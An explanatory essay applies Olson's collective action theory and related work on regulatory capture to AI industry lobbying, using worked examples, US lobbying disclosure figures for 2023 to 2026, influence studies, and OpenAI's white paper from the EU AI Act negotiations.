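# Collective action theory and the tech industry's lobbying advantage in AI policy

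## Olson's argument and what it predicts for AI regulation

Collective action theory, a branch of economics and political science, explains when people with a shared interest will work together to further it. Its central text is *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by the American economist Mancur Olson. Social scientists before Olson mostly assumed that a group with a common interest would organise to pursue it, much as a person pursues a personal interest. Olson argued that this assumption fails for large groups, even when every member is rational and all agree on what they want. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake do organise, and they often beat much larger groups whose members each have a little at stake.

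AI rules tend to divide people in this way. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and a law on those models can cost or save each of them a great deal. Almost everyone else has some stake in how the models behave, but few people have reason to spend a week reading a draft law. American polls have found majorities in favour of rules for AI, yet the industry is better represented than the public when officials write them. Olson's explanation for this kind of mismatch doesn't depend on bribery or public indifference.

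### Who pays for a collective good

A collective good is a benefit that cannot be withheld from any member of a group, including those who did nothing to secure it. Each member is therefore tempted to free ride, or enjoy the good while leaving the work to others. The defeat of a bill is a collective good for the firms it would have regulated, and its passage is one for the people it would have protected. Olson's standard example, in his dictionary entry *Collective action* (2008 edition), is a farmer who wants a tariff on imported crops. If the tariff passes, the farmer gets the higher price with or without having paid dues to the farm lobby, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether it passes.

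Some groups get their collective goods anyway, and Olson gave a condition for when to expect it. Let V be the gain to the whole group, F the fraction of that gain that goes to one member, and C the total cost of obtaining the good. If

F × V > C

then that member comes out ahead even after paying the entire cost alone, and there is a presumption that the group will get the good. (It is only a presumption, because each member might hold back in the hope that another will pay.)

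The member keeps buying the good until F × dV/dT = dC/dT, where T is the amount bought. At that point, its own share of the extra group gain equals the extra cost. The group as a whole would do best if the member continued until the full extra gain equaled the extra cost. Because F is less than one, the member stops earlier and the group gets too little of the good. The burden also falls unevenly. Once the member with the largest F has bought all it wants, the others already enjoy that amount and have no reason to add to it. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

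Olson sorted groups by the result of this calculation. In a *privileged* group, at least one member gains enough to pay the full cost alone. In an *intermediate* group, nobody does, but the members are few enough to notice who is contributing, and they may or may not reach a bargain. In a *latent* group, no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member, so nobody contributes. Large groups also face higher costs of getting organised, before they obtain anything.

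A latent group can still act if it has *selective incentives*, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with journals, educational conventions and help against malpractice suits. The American Farm Bureau Federation had insurance companies that generally dealt only with members. Olson thought both groups' political power was a by-product of selling people something else. A campaign for AI safety rules has few comparable products or services to offer its supporters.

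Business seldom needs such devices, because most industries contain few firms. Olson cited counts by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who found that 153 of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. But Olson regarded all the firms in a country together as a latent group, which runs into organised labour and other large organisations on questions that divide the whole nation. In his view, particular industries won tariffs and tax loopholes while business as a whole failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws. By this reasoning, the AI industry's advantage should shrink if AI stops being a technical matter for one industry and becomes a national issue.

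### A worked example

Suppose a state legislature is considering an AI safety bill. It would cost five firms $1 billion in total, in shares of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent. It would also benefit 40 million residents by $50 each, or $2 billion in total. A $10 million campaign on either side shifts the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, and smaller sums shift it in proportion. Each firm and resident cares only about their own expected gain in dollars.

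One dollar then shifts the chance of passage by one part in 100 million. Multiplying that shift by what each party has at stake gives that party's return on the dollar.

| Party | Stake | Return on $1 | Expected gain from a full $10 million campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest firm | $400 million | $4.00 | $40 million |
| Second firm | $250 million | $2.50 | $25 million |
| Third firm | $150 million | $1.50 | $15 million |
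| Fourth and fifth firms, each | $100 million | $1.00 | $10 million |
| One resident | $50 | $0.0000005 | $5 |

The firms are a privileged group because the campaign costs $10 million and is worth $100 million to them together, so any firm with more than a tenth of the stake gains by paying for all of it. A resident who did the same for the other side would spend $10 million for an expected $5, although the spending would be worth $200 million to the residents together. The firms therefore organise, even though their total stake is half that of the residents.

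Suppose further spending has less effect, so that a second $10 million moves the odds by 3 points and a third by 2. The second instalment is worth $12 million to the largest firm, so it pays. The third is worth $20 million to the industry but only $8 million to the largest firm, so nobody pays for it and lobbying is under-supplied. The largest firm has spent $20 million for an expected gain of $52 million, while the other four share an expected gain of $78 million without spending anything.

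This arithmetic ignores how one side's spending affects the other's. *Summing Up Social Dilemmas*, a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, models both sides in one game. A factory owner stands to gain $250 if a regulation fails, two citizens stand to gain $175 each if it passes, an hour of lobbying costs $100, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total hours. In the only equilibrium, the owner buys one hour and the citizens buy none. If each citizen also bought one hour, each would gain about $17 on net instead of nothing. So the problem can appear with a "public" of only two people, though it is much worse with millions.

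Somebody who cared about all the residents at once could solve their problem. A donor who counts every resident's gain as their own gets $20 of value per dollar, more than any firm does. The self-interested model doesn't cover such a patron, who might be a foundation, a wealthy donor or a firm that pays for advocacy on behalf of people who have not organised themselves. Olson conceded this, and thought his theory "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies. He also allowed, in a footnote about utopian movements, that a tiny share of an infinite benefit might be worth paying for. The same reasoning would cover people who think that AI could end humanity. They believe they have far more than $50 at stake, so the theory applies less well to them than to the average resident.

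### From lobbying to regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, extended Olson's argument from lobbying to the content of regulation. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler concluded from Olson's work that a compact group of producers will solve its collective action problem better than consumers will. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly benefits them. Political parties need votes and resources, and an industry can offer both. If each outsider loses very little from a policy, finding out about it is not worth any outsider's time.

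Stigler also argued that an industry can ask government for cash, control over the entry of new rivals, restrictions on substitute products, or help in fixing prices. In his view, cash is often the worst option because newcomers will arrive to share it, so an industry with political power will usually try to control entry. For AI, this means that companies may use their influence to seek either weaker rules or demanding rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

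Stigler's evidence was suggestive at best. In the early 1930s, American states set weight limits on trucks, which competed with the railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (so trucks were less of a threat) and where roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. His figures on occupational licensing were weaker, and he called it a "plausible" conjecture that concentrated industries can invest more in lobbying. People now use the term regulatory capture when regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on Stigler's article that he never used the phrase there.

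The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory was much too simple. James DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982), a review of a book Wilson edited, describes Wilson's alternative. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics, based on whether a policy's costs are concentrated or diffuse and whether its benefits are concentrated or diffuse. The AI examples here are illustrations.

| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
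|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest-group politics: AI developers against record companies over payment for training data | Entrepreneurial politics: the safety bill in the worked example |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics: a tax break for data centres | Majoritarian politics: AI lessons in every public school |

Olson's logic fits client politics best. It also implies that the safety bill should fail, yet legislatures do pass laws of that type. Wilson explained such laws by pointing to political entrepreneurs, who are legislators, campaigners or officials who take up the diffuse side's cause, often after a scandal or disaster has drawn public attention, and earn votes or reputation by doing so. Because this reward is private, free riding does not stop them.

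DeLong relays an awkward question about the table from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asks what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. This is usually the case with AI. A company can at least estimate next year's compliance costs, but a resident cannot tell whether a safety rule is worth $50, nothing, or their life. That uncertainty probably widens the gap between the two sides.

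### Callander's race

Olson and Stigler mostly take the size of the industry as given, but the AI industry is growing while legislators are still working out what to regulate. Steven Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025), a chapter written for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, builds its theory around that growth. Callander argues that most learning about a technology's harms comes from its use. The industry therefore has to grow before policymakers can find out what the technology does, and growth also brings the industry political power. By the time policymakers know the right rule, the industry may be strong enough to block it. If they could learn about the harms in a laboratory, they should simply wait and then regulate. Earlier work by the economist Joshua Gans compared technologies whose adoption society can reverse with technologies whose adoption it cannot. In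 Callander's account, society becomes less able to reverse adoption as the industry grows.

Market power does not turn into political power one for one. A group's strength depends, for Callander, on what lets it deliver votes to politicians:

- *Numbers*: how many votes lie within the firm, the industry and its value chain.
- *Message*: how sympathetic the public is to the group.
- *Money*.
- *Coverage*: where the votes are, given the electoral system.

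AI developers have money, but they directly employ few people compared with car makers or hospitals, and a public that wants AI regulated is hard to persuade. Callander warns that money may be enough. The cryptocurrency industry used the market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

The race also affects competition within the industry. The first firms to succeed in the market are the first to acquire political power, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Later entrants anticipate this and stay close to that approach so that incumbents can't use the standards against them, which leaves other ways of building the technology unexplored. Callander regards this convergence as pure waste, with none of the offsetting benefits that arise when an industry settles on one approach because it has learned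 to do it well.

He proposes two remedies. The first is to separate markets from politics by giving AI regulation to an independent agency, which legislators cannot easily overrule if doing so takes a supermajority. The industry might capture that agency, so he prefers a new body created early and dedicated to AI. Failing that, the legislature should assign authority to a specific existing agency in advance, so that companies and activists cannot seek out a friendly one. The second remedy is to shape market power before it becomes political power. Regulation could keep the firms with the most money separate from the firms that employ many people and have a popular message. Whether it targets large language models or the applications built on them would affect where those divisions fall. Firms in a divided industry would lobby against each other, and in doing so reveal what they know about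 the technology.

The chapter is five pages of informal argument with no formal model or data of its own, and it only sketches its two remedies. Both need legislation that the industry can fight, which is why Callander stresses acting soon. Under the second remedy, he hopes political competition will bring out firms' private information about harms, but he also cites his own work with Hongyi Li as showing that more market competition makes it harder for a policymaker to extract that information. He does not say which effect would be larger.

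### Objections

The economist Gary Becker gave a more optimistic account of lobbying. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), he argued that groups compete by applying pressure, and that how hard they push depends partly on a policy's deadweight cost, which is a loss to one side that is nobody else's gain. As this cost rises, the groups that benefit from the policy push less hard and the groups that pay for it push harder. On this view, the residents in the worked example should have an edge, because they would lose $2 billion if the bill were defeated, while the firms would save only $1 billion.

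Knowledge Problem's *People are People*, a newsletter essay on public choice economics, replies that Becker cited Olson without absorbing the point that groups differ in their ability to organise. Even if the residents' benefit were ten times larger, at $500 each, a dollar of lobbying would still return one two-hundred-thousandth of a dollar to the person who spends it. Higher stakes add pressure only if somebody is in a position to apply it. A formal paper, *When Olson Meets Dahl*, reaches a related result. Groups form efficiently and lobbying reflects preferences perfectly when everyone knows what each group member wants, but if members can hide how much they care, they free ride and their group's influence weakens. Becker's model does allow for groups that differ in how efficiently they produce pressure, and his mechanism may still matter where both sides have organisations, but it is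 a poor reason to expect that a latent group will be heard.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, raised a different problem in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay written when California's SB 1047 was still a bill. AI firms are not the only concentrated interest. Ball expects AI to threaten the incomes of doctors, lawyers and teachers over ten or twenty years, and all three groups have political influence. He imagines an agency set up to police catastrophic risks from the largest models. Few catastrophes appear, and the staff want to prove their worth. Parents begin to teach their children at home with models the agency oversees, which alarms the teachers' unions. Under pressure from legislators and unions, the agency re-examines the developer's safety paperwork, finds it inadequate and perhaps sues. The legislature rewards the agency with more staff and wider powers.

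The groups in Ball's story fit Olson's theory, since his dictionary entry names physicians and lawyers among the groups that organise early and well because their associations control things like certification, referrals and insurance. The agency's motive is less convincing. DeLong reports that Wilson saw some empire-building in the regulators he studied but was struck more by how defensive and anxious to avoid scandal they were. A defensive agency might still do what Ball fears, since Wilson thought that fear of scandal also leads agencies to write more rules. Ball's story is a thought experiment, and it supports a narrower conclusion than "do not regulate models". The losers in it are families who would have liked cheap tutoring, and they are a diffuse interest too, so his argument changes which organised group wins.

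Ball and Callander disagree over the remedy. Callander wants a dedicated agency to guard against the AI industry's influence, but Ball thinks everyone else's lobbyists would compete to control it. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers, who would volunteer for oversight in return for protection from lawsuits over what their users do. Much of the disagreement is about which group is more likely to gain control of the regulator, and that will depend on how much discretion the law gives it.

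The strongest objection to a simple reading of Olson is that AI firms may not share an interest, while his condition assumes a group that wants the same thing. In Stigler's account, railways and truckers fought over the same weight limits, and in Callander's, early entrants use standards against late ones. Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article that applies Olson and Stigler to technology law, predicts that the largest companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them. In the five-firm example, if the bill costs the largest firm $400 million but drives away rivals who would have taken $500 million of its profits, that firm gains from passage and will pay to support the bill. Olson's theory still predicts that the firm with the largest stake will spend, but it no longer predicts whether that firm will support or oppose the bill.

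### What the evidence can check

Four predictions survive these objections well enough to test.

1. *A few large firms pay most of the industry's bill.* Spending should be more unequal than the firms' stakes are, because the largest one stops only when its own share of the gain runs out. Contributions in proportion to size would suggest that the firms have found a way to share costs, which Olson thought possible in small groups but hard.
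2. *Smaller firms free ride.* They should spend little of their own on industry-wide questions. If they lobby heavily against the large firms, that points to a conflict of interest within the industry, and the gains from lobbying are then not a collective good for all of it.
3. *The public side depends on patrons.* Its money should come from foundations, wealthy donors and sympathetic companies, with small dues from millions of people contributing little. Olson accepted a test of this kind for farmers: if a new farm organisation kept prices up by voluntary restraint, without violence or other selective incentives, that would tend to refute him. A mass-membership AI safety group living on dues alone would be a similar embarrassment.
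4. *Outcomes lean towards industry most when the public is not watching.* Companies should do best in technical drafting and late amendments, and worst in elections and widely reported votes, where taking a position costs a citizen almost nothing and a political entrepreneur has something to win.

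## Who pays for AI lobbying: disclosure records and studies of influence

Olson's argument implies that a few large firms will pay most of the industry's lobbying costs and that smaller ones will free ride. In the United States, the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act makes part of this spending public. Each quarter, lobbying firms report what each client paid them, and organisations with their own lobbyists report what they spent, including fees to outside firms. The reports also list the lobbyists, the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and the issues they raised.

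Federal lobbying reports leave out much of the information needed to test Olson's theory. Filers pick broad issue areas from a fixed list, which includes taxes and defence but not AI, and describe the details in a free-text box. They don't have to divide their spending between issues or state which side they took. Munis (2026) reported in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* that in spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing Illinois bills on AI developers' liability. Federal reports don't cover state lobbying, but if the two companies had backed opposing bills in Congress, their filings could have looked almost identical.

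### What the companies spend

In 2023, OpenAI spent only $260,000 on lobbying, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, and Anthropic about $210,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic spent $3.1 million and OpenAI nearly $3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). The growth rates in that article imply 2024 spending of roughly $0.7 million for Anthropic and $1.8 million for OpenAI. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

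The older technology companies still spend more. Their 2025 totals in the table come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The second-quarter 2026 figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), except Alphabet's, which comes from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day* (2026).

| Company | All of 2025 | April to June 2026 |
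|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | $4.36 million |
| Alphabet | $13.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | nearly $3 million | $1.20 million |

Alphabet files lobbying disclosures through several subsidiaries. Google alone accounts for $3.57 million of Alphabet's second-quarter figure. The 2025 total may not cover the same subsidiaries, so a growth rate calculated from this row would be unreliable.

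Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 22 percent more than in the second quarter, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That increase implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the three companies' totals in the table add up to only $4.42 million.

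The most likely explanation is double counting. A company's own total already includes what it paid to outside firms, and those firms report the same fees as income, so adding both kinds of filing counts the fees twice. The gap also appears in earlier years. POGO's figures imply around $18.5 million for the three companies in 2024 and 2025 combined, while the companies' own totals come to about $14 million. Double counting is a guess about POGO's method, but a growth rate can still be accurate despite it if the method stays the same. A 22 percent rise from $4.42 million gives about $5.4 million for the third quarter.

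Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That total includes the full fee from every filing that mentioned AI or a related term, such as robotics or smart glasses, even if most of the work concerned something else. It leaves out the cost of companies' in-house lobbyists, so it could be higher or lower than actual spending on AI lobbying.

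Combining such figures into a trend is also risky. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reports $53 million in fees for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the "record" $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government had reported for the last quarter of that year.

### Who hires the lobbyists

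OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, up more than 190 percent from 2022 (ABC News, *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*). It counted 648 companies in 2024 (*AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty*, 2025).

The most detailed count comes from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants AI regulated. For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying filings for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles, and found just over 300 clients in 2022 and more than 1,000 in 2025. The count depends heavily on the search terms, as OpenSecrets' figures imply only about 160 clients for 2022. In 2025, 3,570 people lobbied on these issues at least once, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists.

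Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each lobbyist-client pairing. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82 percent. The other 1,094 include unions and universities as well as advocacy organisations, so the share working for AI safety or consumer protection must be well below 18 percent. These counts also do not measure effort, because a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year counts as much as one who worked on nothing else.

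Corporate interests are also divided. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, which Bloomberg Government compares to Nvidia's spending on outside firms. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Both music groups want AI companies to respect copyright. The lobbying totals therefore include money spent against AI companies as well as by them, and much of the opposing money comes from other concentrated interests.

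### Do the largest firms pay most?

Meta, Alphabet and Amazon accounted for 69 percent of the lobbying spending in the table for the second quarter of 2026. The totals cover everything each company lobbies on, which for Meta includes children's online safety, privacy and energy, so they don't establish that AI lobbying follows Olson's prediction, though they appear to fit it. Assuming OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied only on AI, Meta would have had to devote more than 53 percent of its lobbying spending to AI to outspend the two combined on the subject.

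Nobody outside Meta knows that percentage, but headcounts give a rough indication. Munis reports that Meta had 86 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, while Tanglis and O'Grady found 55 who lobbied for Meta on AI at some point in 2025. The periods differ, but it seems that about a third of Meta's lobbyists didn't work on AI and that the rest also worked on other issues. The two labs may well have spent more on AI lobbying than Meta did.

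By headcount, AI lobbying isn't very concentrated. Tanglis and O'Grady's list of the biggest hirers has 31 organisations, from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce with 91 lobbyists to Walmart with 28. Together they account for 1,233 pairings, a fifth of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list. Software and services companies make up only 30 percent of the corporate pairings, and the rest come from industries such as health care, media, finance and defence.

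This doesn't refute Olson, whose condition applies to a group whose members want the same collective good. Hospitals, record companies and chipmakers don't form such a group just because their filings all contain the word "AI". A proper test would take one bill, identify the firms it would affect and compare what each spent lobbying on it with what each stood to gain. Federal reports don't allow this, because they don't split spending by bill. A few firms could be paying for most of the lobbying on a given AI bill, but the reports can't confirm it.

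### Do smaller firms leave the work to others?

If small firms free ride, we would expect them to leave lobbying to trade associations and large companies. Eight of the 31 biggest hirers of lobbyists are associations, with 336 lobbyists between them. But most of these associations represent business in general or industries such as electricity and pharmaceuticals, and their lobbyists work on many issues besides AI.

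The Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, is closer to the AI industry. It spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta alone spent $7.1 million in that quarter, about 17 times as much. The coalition's filings don't show what each member contributed, so we can't tell from them whether the large members pay part of the small members' share.

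Some small firms do pay for lobbyists. Oprysko reports that more than 100 organisations hired them for the first time in early 2026. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, spent $70,000 in 2023 and budgeted $120,000 for 2024. These sums are small, as Olson would expect. The filings only cover organisations that lobbied, so we can't use them to count those that didn't.

Start-ups may also be free riding on their investors. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many of them, spent $1.3 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The firm lobbied on subjects including AI, open-source AI, digital assets and tax. An investor that owns part of many companies shares in each one's gain from a favourable law, so it can meet Olson's condition for paying alone even when none of those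 companies could.

Much of this lobbying seeks private benefits rather than a collective good. A government contract benefits the firm that wins it, so competitors can't free ride on that firm's lobbying. Joel Richard, a technology lobbyist quoted by Bloomberg Government, described companies across the economy as seeking either market advantages or government contracts.

Anthropic's recent growth in lobbying spending follows this pattern. In early 2026 it disputed acceptable military uses of its models with the Pentagon, and its lobbying filing for that quarter listed defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy". In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which took its models offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In both cases, Anthropic had good reason to pay for lobbyists regardless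 of what other AI companies did.

Nvidia's case is less clear-cut. Its lobbying spending rose from $620,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.9 million in the third, when it lobbied on semiconductor trade and export controls. A licence to export one company's chips is a private benefit, but a looser export rule helps every American chipmaker it covers. AMD, which also lobbied on export controls, spent $1.5 million in the same quarter. Because so few firms are affected, each gets a large enough share of the gain to justify paying for some lobbying itself.

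The rise in spending since 2023 is therefore weak evidence that the industry has overcome free riding. Companies would have spent more on lobbying over their own contracts, licences and disputes even if none had lobbied on common rules.

### Does spending buy policy?

Nvidia spent seven times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024, and in 2025 the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled in the same year, but in 2026 it faced a dispute with the Pentagon and export controls on its own models. Neither case shows what the lobbying achieved. Firms often spend more because they are already in trouble, so bad outcomes can follow heavy spending and make lobbying look less effective than it is.

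The best-known attempt to do better is *Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009). They asked a sample of Washington lobbyists which issue they had most recently worked on, which gave 98 issues across many policy areas. They then interviewed lobbyists and officials on different sides of each issue, measured each side's resources and followed the issues for up to four years.

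Money was a poor predictor of who won, partly because rich and poor organisations often worked on the same side, which made resources more equal between sides than between individual groups. Defenders of existing policy had the main advantage. On about 60 percent of the issues, policy had not changed after four years, but when it did change, it often changed a lot.

Business did even worse in a European study. *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) examined the positions of 1,043 interest groups on 70 legislative proposals that the European Commission made between 2008 and 2010. It placed each group's preferred policy, the existing policy and the final law on a common scale. Citizen groups ended up closer to what they wanted than business did, because they often wanted the same changes as the Commission and the European Parliament, while business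 often defended existing policy. Business did better when there was little conflict with citizen groups and when the Parliament had a smaller role.

This measures success rather than influence, since a citizen group that agrees with the Commission may get its way without affecting the outcome. Both studies still give reason to doubt that political power can be inferred directly from a lobbying budget. Tanglis and O'Grady attribute Congress's failure to regulate AI to the surge in corporate lobbyists. But Congress usually fails to act on an issue, and it also passed no general AI law between 2020 and 2022, when AI lobbying was flat by their own count.

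The standard reply is that both studies start too late in the policy process. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that the powerful also win by keeping threatening questions off the agenda. Baumgartner and colleagues drew their issues from lobbyists' current work, and Dür and colleagues drew theirs from formal proposals, so neither sample could include a rule that officials dropped before anyone had to oppose it. Existing policy may also favour business because business won earlier disputes. Baumgartner and colleagues accepted this last point, and thought extra money buys so little partly because the wealthy already have much of what they want.

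Federal policy includes few rules specific to AI, so developers that oppose new federal rules can win if Congress does nothing. Getting rid of state laws is harder because it requires new federal action. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* recounts how Republicans tried in 2025 to suspend state AI laws for ten years through a clause in a large budget bill, but Congress removed the clause at the last minute. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws. Major AI companies favoured a single federal standard and had plenty of money for lobbying, but they couldn't get Congress to enact one. The executive order didn't need a vote in Congress, but a later president can undo it more easily than a law.

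### Influence outside the reports

Not everyone who is paid to influence policy has to register as a lobbyist. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, hired the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners to help with its messaging. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody disclosed the fee. Data centre companies also work through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's stakeholder process, which lobbying reports don't cover. Tanglis and O'Grady note that a former chairman's consulting firm represents the Data Center Coalition in that process for one regional electricity market. Donations to super PACs appear in election records instead.

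*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) maps such channels using interviews with 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way industry influences policy, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. This fits the reply to Baumgartner, since his method would miss agenda-setting, the experts' most common answer. But the interviews only show what experts had noticed or worried about before most of the spending in the table. More mentions don't necessarily mean a stronger channel, and outsiders might not see the most effective influence.

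Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and "elusion of law", their term for violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

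The list is a useful catalogue of tactics, but the count reflects what journalists chose to cover, and a public speech is much easier to report than a private meeting. The method also treats an argument against regulation as a sign of capture even if the argument is right. It has no comparison group, and a similar search for the tactics of unions or charities would presumably find some cases too. To show capture in the usual sense, the researchers would need evidence that officials changed a rule in industry's favour and that this harmed the public.

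Public comments leave a better record. When a US agency proposes a rule, anyone can respond in writing, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues the final version. In the theory of information capture, companies overwhelm regulators with more technical material than anyone else can produce or check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI rules and requests for information. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

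Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many as businesses, universities 2.4 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which Tran and colleagues suggest may reflect a division of labour between firms and the associations that represent them. This modestly supports the idea that firms leave some of the work to associations, although the finding concerns legal argument rather than money and applies to large firms as well as small ones.

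The result counts against a simple version of information capture, but it doesn't show that business has less influence. A company can describe its own systems without citing anyone, and regulators may value that more than a list of papers. Tran and colleagues could not measure the effect on regulators, partly because many of the proceedings haven't led to a rule. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they didn't change the binding text.

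Tran and colleagues also excluded 10,452 of the 13,698 comments the agencies received for being under two pages long. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the excluded comments. Members of a latent group will apparently contribute when it takes only a few minutes, but Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found that mass-comment campaigns had little measurable effect on final rules.

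## The EU AI Act: what released documents and the negotiations show

US lobbying reports show what companies spent but contain little detail about what they asked for. In Europe, journalists and campaigners have used freedom of information rules to obtain some of the papers that companies sent to officials, so we can compare the companies' requests with successive drafts of a law.

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and requires disclosure that some others, such as chatbots, are AI. Most remaining uses face few new rules. Foundation models, large AI models that can be adapted to many tasks, don't fit this scheme easily because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. The 2021 proposal had no rules for them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that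 the final law covers them in a separate chapter, under the name "general-purpose AI models".

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each decide what changes they want. Negotiators from all three then meet behind closed doors in "trilogues" to agree on one text, which Parliament and the Council must both approve.

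### OpenAI's white paper

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. The company was concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk, according to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo (2023) used in the Time article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI didn't say what good regulation would look like.

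OpenAI did so that September, in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials. It argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes. It made four main requests.

| OpenAI's request | What happened to the text |
|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose providers that forbid high-risk uses, check for misuse and take reasonable steps against it | Parliament dropped wording that treated these systems as inherently high-risk, and gave foundation models a shorter list of duties |
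| Remove an amendment that made systems high-risk if people could mistake their text for human writing, and rely on transparency rules instead | Parliament left the amendment out |
| Let providers make safety updates without repeating the Act's compliance assessment | Perrigo reports no change |
| Treat AI in hiring and education as high-risk if it materially affects people's prospects, but not if it helps to draft job descriptions or exam questions | An added exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", according to Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now |

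Some of this was sensible drafting advice. The first request concerned a clause under which a provider would have lost its exemption if it had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI pointed out that a company could then keep its exemption by not looking for misuse, and proposed requiring regular checks instead. But OpenAI's wording would also have let developers avoid the high-risk rules largely by relying on their own policies, and Leufer summarized the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

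OpenAI told Perrigo that EU policymakers had asked for its views, and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then. The company also said it supported making foundation models a separate category.

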